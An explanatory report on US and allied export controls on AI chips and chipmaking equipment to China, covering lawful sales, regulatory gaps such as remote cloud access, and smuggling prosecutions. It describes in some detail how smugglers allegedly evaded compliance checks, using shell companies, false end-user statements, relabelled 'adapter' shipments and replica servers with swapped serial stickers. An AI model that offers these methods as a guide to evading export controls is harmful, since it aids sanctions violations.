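# How Chinese entities obtain restricted chips and chipmaking equipment, and how the United States and Taiwan could track it

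## What hardware is restricted, and what counts as evasion?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the memory they use and the machines that make both. The Netherlands and Japan require export licences for chipmaking machines, and Taiwan has its own export controls. Chinese companies, universities and military suppliers still get some of this hardware, or the computing power it provides, through licensed trade, by using gaps in the rules and by breaking the law. Public debate often calls all of this "evasion", which makes it hard to tell how well the controls work or what better enforcement could change.

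### The hardware and its route to a user

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Training and running an AI model both consist mostly of this arithmetic. Nvidia, the American market leader, designs its chips but relies on foundries, which are factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Its main foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

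The foundry builds circuits on a silicon wafer layer by layer, using a lithography machine to print each layer's pattern with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are one generation older. Other machines etch the wafer, deposit material on it and inspect the result. In a 2026 report, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China still depends heavily on the United States and its allies for nearly all this equipment. The committee argues for tighter controls, so its report is partly advocacy. It sees the dependence most clearly in advanced logic chips, which do the calculating, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly.

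TSMC makes the processor for Nvidia's H200, a chip introduced in 2023, and packages it with HBM from a memory company. A server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo then mounts the chip, usually with seven others, in a server, which is a computer for a rack in a data centre. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes customers who buy directly from Nvidia, customers who buy from the server builder, and many smaller customers who buy through middlemen. The few large distributors, among them TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely sell to the final customer. They supply resellers, which are smaller, numerous and spread all over the world, and a reseller supplies the cloud company or laboratory that uses the machine. The end user may therefore be four sales away from Nvidia.

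A shipment through Singapore or Malaysia proves very little about evasion by itself, because chips and their inputs normally cross many borders during production. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip could cross international borders 70 times or more before the product reaches a customer.

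### The American rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces controls on goods that have both civil and military uses, mainly by requiring licences for particular exports. Some controls apply to items on a BIS list of goods, software and technology, which may need a licence depending on where they are going. Others apply to customers. Suppliers need a licence to send controlled items to foreign organisations on the Entity List, such as the Chinese technology company Huawei. Controls can also depend on use, so that an otherwise unrestricted item needs a licence if the buyer intends to make advanced chips with it. Since 2022, American people and firms have also needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even when the work involves no American goods.

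American export controls would have limited reach if they covered only goods leaving the United States, since TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan and ASML builds its machines in the Netherlands. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to certain foreign-made goods if they were produced with American technology or software, or with equipment derived from them. In December 2024 BIS widened the rule to cover foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American-origin circuits. The definition of "American-origin" includes chips made on American machines, so CSIS concluded that effectively every chip on earth counts. Enforcing the rule abroad is harder than claiming jurisdiction, because American allies mostly have no equivalent rule and BIS needs their cooperation to see a foreign company's records or visit its premises.

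The first broad controls came on 7 October 2022. According to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, the equipment restrictions took effect that day, the restrictions on American support for Chinese factories five days later, and those on advanced chips and supercomputers on 21 October. Nvidia responded with slightly slower chips for Chinese customers, which BIS judged still gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Sales of these chips were legal until BIS restricted them too in an October 2023 update. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on one of these chip types, the H800. Further rules in December 2024 covered HBM and added 140 companies to the Entity List, and a January 2025 rule dealt with Chinese designers who order chips from foreign foundries.

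Nvidia next tried to stay within the limits with the H20. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates computing capacity, puts China's H20 imports at almost $18 billion between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when a Commerce Department licence requirement halted the trade. Three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration told Nvidia that it could resume shipments. Beijing then restricted H20 imports.

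The H200 is a much stronger chip, a generation behind Nvidia's current Blackwell line. Until 2026, applications to export it to China faced a "presumption of denial", meaning that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally refuse them. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into force on 15 January. BIS now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance" below 21,000. Total processing performance is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores just under 16,000, while a Blackwell B200 scores about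 36,000.

The exporter must also certify a good deal:

- The sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States or take foundry capacity away from American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will check every shipment before export, though it may test a sample of the chips.
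- The Chinese buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. An H200 shipped to China from a warehouse in Singapore still faces the presumption of denial, as does one bound for a Chinese company's data centre in a third country.

This opened a potentially large lawful channel. The Select Committee cited reports that more than 400,000 H200s could reach China's leading AI firms, but few were shipped for months. Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees BIS, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries in August,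 to ByteDance and Tencent. By then Beijing was issuing its own import licences, and most of the chips that the United States allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's Hopper family to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

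China seems to have caused most of the delay. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, described H200s piling up in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval. Kessler had reportedly pressed BIS staff to clear exports faster, sometimes over other departments' objections. The US government also had a financial interest in the sales, since Nvidia had agreed to give it 25% of the revenue.

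In early December 2026, an American licence for the H200 is still possible, but Nvidia is not shipping the chip, and Blackwell chips remain off limits. Congress may soon write part of this into law. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 9 December 2026) reported that the House's final version of the annual defence bill contained three export-control measures. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, the Chip Security Act addresses chip diversion, and the MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment. Congress had not yet passed the bill.

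### Lawful purchase, legal gaps and violations

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, lawfully bought the Nvidia H200 chips it received in August 2026. The United States had licensed the export, and China had licensed the import.

ByteDance has also used a company called Aolani Cloud to gain access to about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia, according to reports cited by the House Select Committee on the CCP. American policy keeps B200s out of China, but ByteDance used these chips over a network while they stayed in Malaysia, and the export rules at the time governed where a chip went far more than who used it remotely. Epoch AI also describes such arrangements as generally permitted, subject to end-use and sanctions-list checks. On the reported facts, ByteDance used a gap in the controls, acting against their purpose without breaching them. Regulators can close such gaps. A BIS rule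 of November 2026 puts new limits on chip sales to third-party data centres abroad, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

A violation breaks the export rules. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of restricted AI chips to China through their company, ALX Solutions. They allegedly made at least 21 shipments by way of Singapore and Malaysia. Most of the big cases are still allegations, and Epoch AI notes that those behind its own smuggling estimate are largely unproven in court.

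The chip model alone does not show whether a sale was lawful. Selling an H20 to a firm in Shanghai was lawful in March 2025, but by May, selling one without a licence was a violation. By August, Washington was allowing sales to resume and Beijing had become the obstacle. A photograph of an H20 in a Chinese server room therefore cannot establish a violation unless the date of the sale is known. The same applies to the older A100 chips that DeepSeek reportedly stockpiled before the October 2022 controls.

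Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, as Epoch AI points out, and reporters have found dozens of sellers on online marketplaces there. The United States still claims authority over those sales, because its law covers transfers within a foreign country as well as exports. Avellar and Grunewald quote the official maxim that "the law follows the goods". A dealer in Shenzhen can therefore violate American law while complying with Chinese law. BIS can impose a civil penalty on such a dealer without anyone's consent, but a criminal trial requires an arrest, and China has no extradition treaty with the United States.

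### When a seller answers for a resale

A server may be lawfully sold several times before somebody diverts it, meaning sends it to an unauthorised person, place or use. Whether the earlier sellers are liable depends on what they knew. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them. *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's know-your-customer guidance, also points to the ban on proceeding with a transaction while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

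"Knowledge" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. The law firm Davis Polk, writing about banks' duties under the same regulations, notes that awareness of a high probability of a violation can be enough, and that BIS can infer knowledge from conscious disregard of the facts or wilful blindness. In practice, much depends on "red flags", circumstances that suggest the goods may be diverted. A seller who notices one must make enquiries before proceeding, and may not "self-blind" by avoiding relevant information. In the ALX case, an obvious red flag was that payment allegedly came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China instead of the stated end users. A bank or freight company that noticed the mismatch would have had good reason to stop and ask about it.

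This still leaves sellers a lot of leeway. A distributor who asks for an end-use statement, receives a plausible one and sees nothing odd has probably met the standard, even if the statement is false. Each resale also makes it harder to show what the original seller knew about the final buyer.

A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, helped divert AI technology to China, according to The Business Times. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told lawmakers on 1 December 2026 that the company had complied with all export-control laws and had not knowingly diverted chips. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness" to national security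 risks. The phrase has a legal meaning, but Mast was describing answers given in a closed-door interview, and his remark does not show that Nvidia knew about a particular diversion.

### Washington's reasons and Beijing's objection

The US government justified the 2022 controls mainly on military grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that it aimed to restrict China's ability to buy and make high-end chips "used in military applications". It was also worried about exascale supercomputers, which perform a billion billion calculations a second. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), a law firm's summary, the agency said that China was developing these machines rapidly and that they had military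 uses, among others. Thea Kendler, then an assistant secretary of commerce, added that China was using these capabilities to surveil its own citizens. BIS based the licence requirement for American support of Chinese chip factories on a possible link to weapons of mass destruction, a judgement that CSIS calls novel.

Another motive has been to stay ahead of China commercially and technologically. "No way are we going to let them catch up," said Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, in December 2023. Refusing sales serves both this aim and that of keeping chips from the Chinese military, but licensing is harder to reconcile with both. Customer screening might keep licensed chips from the military, if it works, but any large sale to a Chinese AI company would still work against preserving the US lead, even if the buyer is civilian.

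That disagreement recurs in the debate over the H200 decision. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Kessler argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The Select Committee replies that every H200 sent to China eases a Chinese shortage and uses up memory and packaging capacity that American firms need. It also quotes Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association: "The purpose of importing is to catch up better." The committee has the stronger argument about the lead, since Wei is describing the outcome that Raimondo wanted to prevent.

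Beijing objects to the controls themselves. In July 2026, when Congress moved to put the three measures into the defence bill, it denounced the controls as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It has also warned countries that follow Washington's lead. Tan Jian, China's ambassador to the Netherlands, said in an interview that China "won't just swallow this". Beijing has also been building similar controls of its own. Its export-control regulation of October 2024 outlined a counterpart to the American Entity List, and it has used import approvals to keep out H20s and H200s that Washington was willing to let China buy. Because Beijing rejects the American rules, it has little reason to help enforce them, so most enforcement has to happen before the goods reach China.

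## How are AI chips and servers smuggled into China?

In the cases American prosecutors have brought, smuggling usually begins with an ordinary purchase. A buyer gets chips or servers from an established seller, lies about who will use them, and then moves them to China, often through a third country. The seller is paid and the paperwork looks complete. To expose the scheme, an investigator has to find where the paperwork doesn't match the movement of the goods or the money.

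Most public knowledge of these schemes comes from criminal charges, and many of the cases are unfinished. A guilty plea settles what that defendant did, but prosecutors still have to prove their case against everyone else. According to the latest reports, the main cases stand as follows:

| Case | Goods | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion sold to a company in Southeast Asia; at least $510 million of this allegedly went to China within a few weeks | Admitted by one man, Willy Sun. Alleged against Wally Liaw, who pleaded not guilty, and against Steven Chang and Sam Shao, who are at large |
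| Hao Global, Texas | About $160 million of Nvidia chips, including attempted exports | Admitted by Alan Hao Hsu. Alleged against two others, who pleaded not guilty |
| ALX Solutions, California | Tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips | Alleged: two people charged in August 2025 |
| California technology company | More than $300 million of servers | Alleged: owner arrested |
| Singapore fraud case | Servers bought from American suppliers | Alleged: three men charged in February 2025 |

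### From purchase to delivery

A smuggler needs a buyer that a server company will accept, and a company with little real business can be enough. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, used a Houston shell company, Hao Global, to buy thousands of Nvidia chips from Lenovo, according to The Wire China, an online magazine that examined the court documents. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors in a Tampa case allege the buyer was Janford Realtor, a property company that had never completed a property deal. Fronts like these leave traces in company registers and in their business history, which can show that the buyer has no obvious use for data-centre chips.

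The customer behind the front company is harder to identify. Hsu's second order was for Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company whose only owner on paper is a person named Wang Lei. The Wire China found that Fortune Global's website was set up with an email address belonging to Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen. One of Fortune Global's suppliers had also described Fortune Global in regulatory filings as a Shengda subsidiary. This is decent evidence that Shengda controls Fortune Global, though the two companies have no ownership link on record. Shengda did not answer the magazine's questions, and Fortune Global's website went offline after the magazine contacted Shengda.

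Next, the buyer has to tell the seller who will use the hardware. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that his first order was for a user in the United States, when the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. For the second order, he named an AI company in Thailand. The first lie was especially useful because a sale within the United States is not an export. Lenovo later called the transaction a "standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who had falsified its identity and paperwork.

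Smugglers who name a false end user leave a written statement that investigators can check. Investigators can ask the named company whether it ordered anything, or find out whether it has a building with enough power to run the machines. The seller could make the same checks before shipping, but it has less reason to, because it loses the sale if the statement proves false.

The goods then travel to a country where their arrival attracts less scrutiny. Prosecutors in Los Angeles say that the ALX shipments were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. Neither destination required a licence at the time, so the papers seemed valid when the goods left. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes a similar plan, in which three people allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company to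 ship illegally to China through Thailand.

Each leg of the journey produces customs declarations and transport records, and sometimes one company holds most of them. One logistics company collected Hsu's first order from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, took it to New York, and flew it to Singapore and then Hong Kong. Its records covered the whole route, including the final leg to Hong Kong, which contradicted what Hsu had told Lenovo.

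The Commerce Department has since made it harder to smuggle chips through third countries. On 16 November 2026 it announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States, according to EconoTimes. An exporter who truthfully declares AI servers for Singapore will now normally have to explain who wants them, but exporters can also lie about what they are shipping.

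Workers in warehouses around New York allegedly opened shipments from Lenovo and covered Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels reading "SANDKYAN", a meaningless brand name. BIS investigators allege that Fanyue Gong, a former IBM engineer, directed the work through a Chinese-language group chat with 20 to 30 members. The exporters then declared the goods as "adapters" and sent them to Canada. Investigators found five shipments that had passed through the warehouses and think the chips probably went on to China.

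A new label may fool an official who reads only the label and the declaration, but it also creates evidence. A pallet labeled as adapters may be worth far more than adapters would be, and everyone in a group chat of more than 20 people is a possible witness.

American investigators know least about the last leg into China, because it usually begins and ends outside the United States. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say a logistics company repacked servers in unmarked boxes before sending them on. The most useful evidence may then be at the declared user's site, where an inspector can check whether the servers are still there, as they should be.

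Chinese buyers often pay before the chips move. On 15 January 2025, Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hao Global. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order. Two Chinese companies paid Hao Global through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan. A bank that saw both January payments had reason to ask why a Hong Kong logistics firm was funding a Texas company's order from Lenovo, and could have done so a month before the first chips from that order moved. The mismatched payments in the ALX case are the same kind of evidence.

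The evidence is therefore plentiful but spread across different companies. Lenovo had Hsu's false statement, the logistics company had the route, and the banks had the transfers. Each could have become suspicious without seeing the others' records, but generally only a government with the legal power to demand those records can compare them.

### The Super Micro case

The largest known prosecution concerns Super Micro Computer, a server builder in San Jose, California. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men associated with the company. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors did not name Super Micro, but the company confirmed that the case involves its people.

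The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers from Super Micro as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan. The servers then went to Company-1 in Southeast Asia, which used a logistics company to put them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The defendants discussed quantities and Chinese delivery addresses on encrypted messaging apps. Neither they nor Super Micro had a licence for the exports.

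The Taiwanese leg ran from one Super Micro site to another, so a customs officer checking only that shipment would have seen a well-known manufacturer moving its own products. The false information concerned Company-1, which appeared later in the chain.

The Justice Department says Company-1 paid roughly $2.5 billion for servers between 2024 and 2025. Many accounts of the case give this figure as the value of the smuggled technology, but it is closer to an upper limit for this one customer. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. They clearly believe that much more went at other times, but they have not published a total.

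As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the March indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds removed. Prosecutors allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, worked with Company-1's executives to control what auditors could see, and helped to produce false lease agreements so that Company-1 appeared to have enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying. They also allege that Liaw pressed compliance staff who raised concerns to "speed up their compliance review", according to AP's *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026).

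Export rules rely on the seller to question the buyer. In this case, a co-founder of the seller allegedly helped the buyer give false answers, and could also put pressure on the employees asking the questions. If the allegations are true, better paperwork would not fix this weakness.

Super Micro says it was a victim. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote that the defendants had deceived the company and broken its policies. Super Micro cut ties with them, Liaw resigned from the board, and the independent directors opened an investigation that also covers the company's wider trade-compliance programme. Prosecutors have not charged the company. They describe its compliance team as a target of the deception, which partly supports Super Micro's claim. Their account does not establish whether other managers should have noticed sooner that one customer in Southeast Asia was buying billions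 of dollars' worth of servers.

### The replica servers

By the summer of 2025, according to prosecutors, Super Micro wanted to check that Company-1's servers were still in Southeast Asia, but many were already in China. The defendants and their associates allegedly filled the storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of Super Micro's machines.

Super Micro's auditors visited in August 2025, and its compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors say the auditors were looking at replicas.

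Some of the same replicas were allegedly used again that December, when the Commerce Department arranged an end-use check, an official visit to confirm who has an exported item. Beforehand, Sun and another broker unpacked the replicas, used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes, and put the replicas back into Super Micro packaging. EconoTimes dates the recording of this work to 18 December, the eve of the inspection. Sun then allegedly answered questions while pretending to be an assistant at a law firm that represented Company-1.

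The method works because auditors normally check stock in a warehouse by matching a list of serial numbers to boxes and perhaps looking inside. A replica with the right casing and sticker passes this check. It would fail if the auditor switched it on, but servers in storage are not running, and the false leases gave auditors a reason to believe that Company-1 had somewhere to install them later.

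This is one of the better-supported allegations in the case. The Justice Department published photographs of replicas in a Company-1 warehouse and surveillance images that it says show Sun and the other broker preparing them. The operation was also hard to conceal for ever, because somebody had to make or buy thousands of convincing server cases, store them and arrange them twice in four months.

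Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 to his part in the wider scheme, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). He admitted four counts of conspiracy, which were to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026). His plea agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask for it. He could therefore be an important witness, although defence lawyers can point out that he has a strong reason to please the government before his sentencing in September 2027.

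Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, with a court date in May 2027. The export-control conspiracy charge carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. Chang, who prosecutors say lives in Taiwan, remains a fugitive.

### Sam Shao and Megaspeed

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one and adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a 52-year-old Chinese citizen who runs an electronics company, as a defendant. *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) describes a conspiracy to divert servers to China, including for Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, and its customers. This seems to be the first time American law enforcement has formally linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving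 Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026).

Prosecutors say that Shao paid for servers and coordinated their shipment to China, using his own companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and for customers in China. One of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The US attorney in Manhattan said that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. If prosecutors can prove this, the case would involve the kind of buyer the controls are mainly meant to stop. Few other smuggling cases have an identified military connection.

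Megaspeed's alleged role differs from Company-1's. Super Micro had put a compliance hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an account produced with AI tools. Sun allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed was not a customer because it could not pass Super Micro's checks. Prosecutors say Liaw then asked Sun to place the order through a Japanese company and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. Farrell (2026), in *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*, also describes the Japanese front company, which was to buy more than 1,000 servers, some with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and ship them to Megaspeed.

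Company-1 was probably not Megaspeed, because it was buying from Super Micro in its own name throughout this period. Prosecutors appear to be describing two routes that involved the same small group of people. Company-1 allegedly pretended to be the end user in one, while in the other Megaspeed was unable to buy in its own name and allegedly needed another company to buy for it.

A blocked buyer can stay in the market. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Super Micro's hold followed in February 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list in June. On 1 April, Liaw allegedly thanked Shao by text for "bringing big business". In July, he allegedly told Shao that Super Micro was starting to take orders for Nvidia servers and asked him to "quickly order 256 servers". The July message does not identify the intended user, but it suggests that neither company's decision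 had ended Shao's access to a seller.

Megaspeed grew out of 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state, and quickly became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. The article draws on a Bloomberg investigation, which found that Megaspeed had imported more Nvidia hardware than its declared data centres seemed able to hold. American officials had noticed the same discrepancy, and Singapore's government confirmed that it was investigating possible export-control violations.

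Such a gap is a good reason to investigate but weak evidence of smuggling. The missing machines might be in China, in storage, or in a data centre that Megaspeed has not disclosed. A cloud company can also have many Chinese customers who use its chips remotely while the chips stay where they are. Investigators would have to find the machines to know which explanation is right.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company blacklisted Megaspeed because Megaspeed would not open some boxes, Oreskovic reports. In 2025 Nvidia said that it had no evidence of diversion, and Huang repeated in early December 2026 that it had found none involving Megaspeed. He promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. After the new indictment, Nvidia said that it was cooperating with the government.

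These statements are consistent but offer little reassurance. Nvidia cannot open the boxes, so it has neither confirmed nor ruled out that its chips are inside. Huang also testified that diversion was hard to control because it probably came from a "customer's customer's customer". That fits the Company-1 route fairly well, since Nvidia supplied Super Micro, which supplied Company-1, which allegedly supplied buyers in China. The explanation is less convincing for Megaspeed, which called itself a leading Nvidia partner and was itself a very large buyer.

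Megaspeed denies any connection with the scheme. Its chief executive, Tan Yong Pong, said on 9 December that Shao had never been an employee and had no authority to act for the company, according to ABC News' *Megaspeed distances itself from Chinese CEO accused in scheme* (2026). The company called anything Shao did in its name "entirely unrelated to the company" and said it might sue him. It has also said that its business is lawful and that it is investigating internally.

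The dispute is therefore largely about whether Shao was acting for Megaspeed. Prosecutors allege that he worked closely with a Megaspeed executive they call Owner-1, and they quote messages in which Shao sent Liaw a photograph from the home of the "Megaspeed boss". The messages show a personal connection, but someone who knows an executive can still use the company's name without permission. Delivery records for the servers ordered through Japan would be much better evidence. If Megaspeed received or paid for the servers, its denial would be hard to sustain.

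The description of Owner-1 matches Alice Huang, a former head of Megaspeed. Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, has acknowledged having an affair with her. Prosecutors have charged neither of them, and Attorney General Todd Blanche has said the Justice Department has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law. The relationship explains some of the attention from Congress and is a fair reason for someone other than Nvidia to check what happened to Megaspeed's chips.

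### The smaller cases

The Hao Global case shows in unusual detail how a smuggling scheme fails, because Hsu has pleaded guilty and federal agents ended up negotiating with the would-be buyers. Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from Lenovo for about $160 million, or around $23,000 each. The Justice Department's total includes attempted exports, so it overstates how much reached China. The first order was for 60 baseboards, which are circuit boards carrying up to eight chips each. They cost $10.8 million and reached Hong Kong without much difficulty. In February 2025, Hsu tried to export chips from the second order through Atlanta, but BIS agents detained the shipment.

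He then turned to the New York warehouses. In early May, investigators were told that a New Jersey warehouse held pallets of Nvidia chips bound for China. BIS sent in an undercover agent and soon quietly removed the chips. The smugglers apparently thought somebody had stolen them. On 20 May, a person connected with Fortune Global offered the undercover agent $1 million for the chips' return, provided a team could inspect them first.

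Benlin Yuan, co-chief executive of the data-centre company Asiacom Americas, allegedly organised the inspection. BIS agents watched on camera as the team opened SANDKYAN boxes and compared the contents with photographs of Nvidia-labelled hardware. The $1 million arrived in a government-controlled account. When the smugglers came back with three large trucks, agents detained the chips again.

The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) filed a sworn complaint against Yuan on 28 November 2025, accusing him of conspiring to break export-control law. He and Gong had both pleaded not guilty by early March 2026 and faced a jury trial in Houston. The department announced the case on the same day that President Trump said China could buy H200s, the model of many of the chips in the case. Although these sales later became possible with a licence, Hsu is still guilty because he had no licence and lied to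 Lenovo.

Lenovo says it has a rigorous compliance programme and cooperated with the authorities, and the court documents do not suggest that it took part in the scheme. Erich Grunewald, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, still asks whether it should have done more to check its customer. The question seems fair, because Hao Global was a shell company placing orders worth tens of millions of dollars, and a few enquiries about its business might have raised doubts. Super Micro's case was harder for an honest compliance officer to detect, because the buyer allegedly had leases, replica machines and a senior ally inside the seller.

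The ALX case is simpler than either because the company allegedly exported the goods itself. The public evidence suggests that its 21 or more shipments needed no replica servers or fake brand, because goods bound for Singapore and Malaysia attracted little scrutiny. Prosecutors have no huge corporate network to explain, but they must show that the chips were going to China and that the defendants knew it. Payments from Chinese companies are strong evidence of who wanted the goods, but do not by themselves show where each shipment ended up.

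The second-largest American case by value is in California. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reported that federal authorities arrested a technology company owner who allegedly helped smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers with Nvidia components to China. If the government's claims are accurate, this business handled nearly twice the value of the Hao Global scheme.

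In February 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud, accusing them of deceiving server suppliers about who would finally use the machines. Prosecutors can prove this charge without showing a breach of American export rules, which is useful because Singapore does not enforce those rules as its own. However, a conviction would not necessarily prove that the servers reached China. Taiwan has also started a prosecution, in the port city of Keelung.

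Nobody knows how typical these cases are. Investigators found the relabelled chips in New Jersey after a tip. Without it, the chips might have followed the earlier shipments to Canada. Grunewald says the informant acted "out of the goodness of their heart". A bill in Congress would improve the incentives to report violations, and Grunewald would like BIS to be able to pay informants, perhaps with a share of the penalty.

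Even that prosecution may not have reached everyone involved. Two loads of Nvidia chips headed for the New Jersey warehouse came from a separate vendor in Massachusetts, which the Justice Department had not charged. Grunewald thinks many smugglers are opportunists who run a legitimate trading company, notice how much Chinese buyers will pay for Nvidia chips, and start selling to them. They do not need a group like the one around Super Micro, and arresting one of them does little to stop others.

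## How do Chinese firms use restricted chips that stay outside China?

A Chinese company can avoid smuggling heavy servers across borders by renting computing power over the internet from servers that stay outside China. Until November 2026, American law mostly allowed this, so Chinese AI companies could lawfully use chips that suppliers needed a licence to send them.

### How remote access works

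Suppose an AI company in Beijing wants to train a model on Nvidia B200s. A cloud company in Malaysia buys the chips, puts them in a data centre and remains their owner. The Beijing company gets a login and the right to use a certain number of chips for a certain time. In guidance on its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide chip-licensing plan of January 2025, BIS acknowledged that different parties may own the data centre, secure it, own the chips and use the computing power.

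The firm's engineers send their code and training data to the servers in Malaysia. Over weeks or months, the chips there adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. After training, the engineers can download the weights to China and run the model on whatever chips they have there. They can also leave a copy in Malaysia and serve customers from it.

In this process, a control on shipments covers only the delivery of the chips to Malaysia, and for most of this period a delivery to a non-Chinese company there needed no licence. The rental did not count as a second export. BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its regulations, and it took the same view in 2014, according to an analysis by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The AI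 Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of some models, but BIS never enforced it and has now removed that control.

### Renting, leasing and buying through a subsidiary

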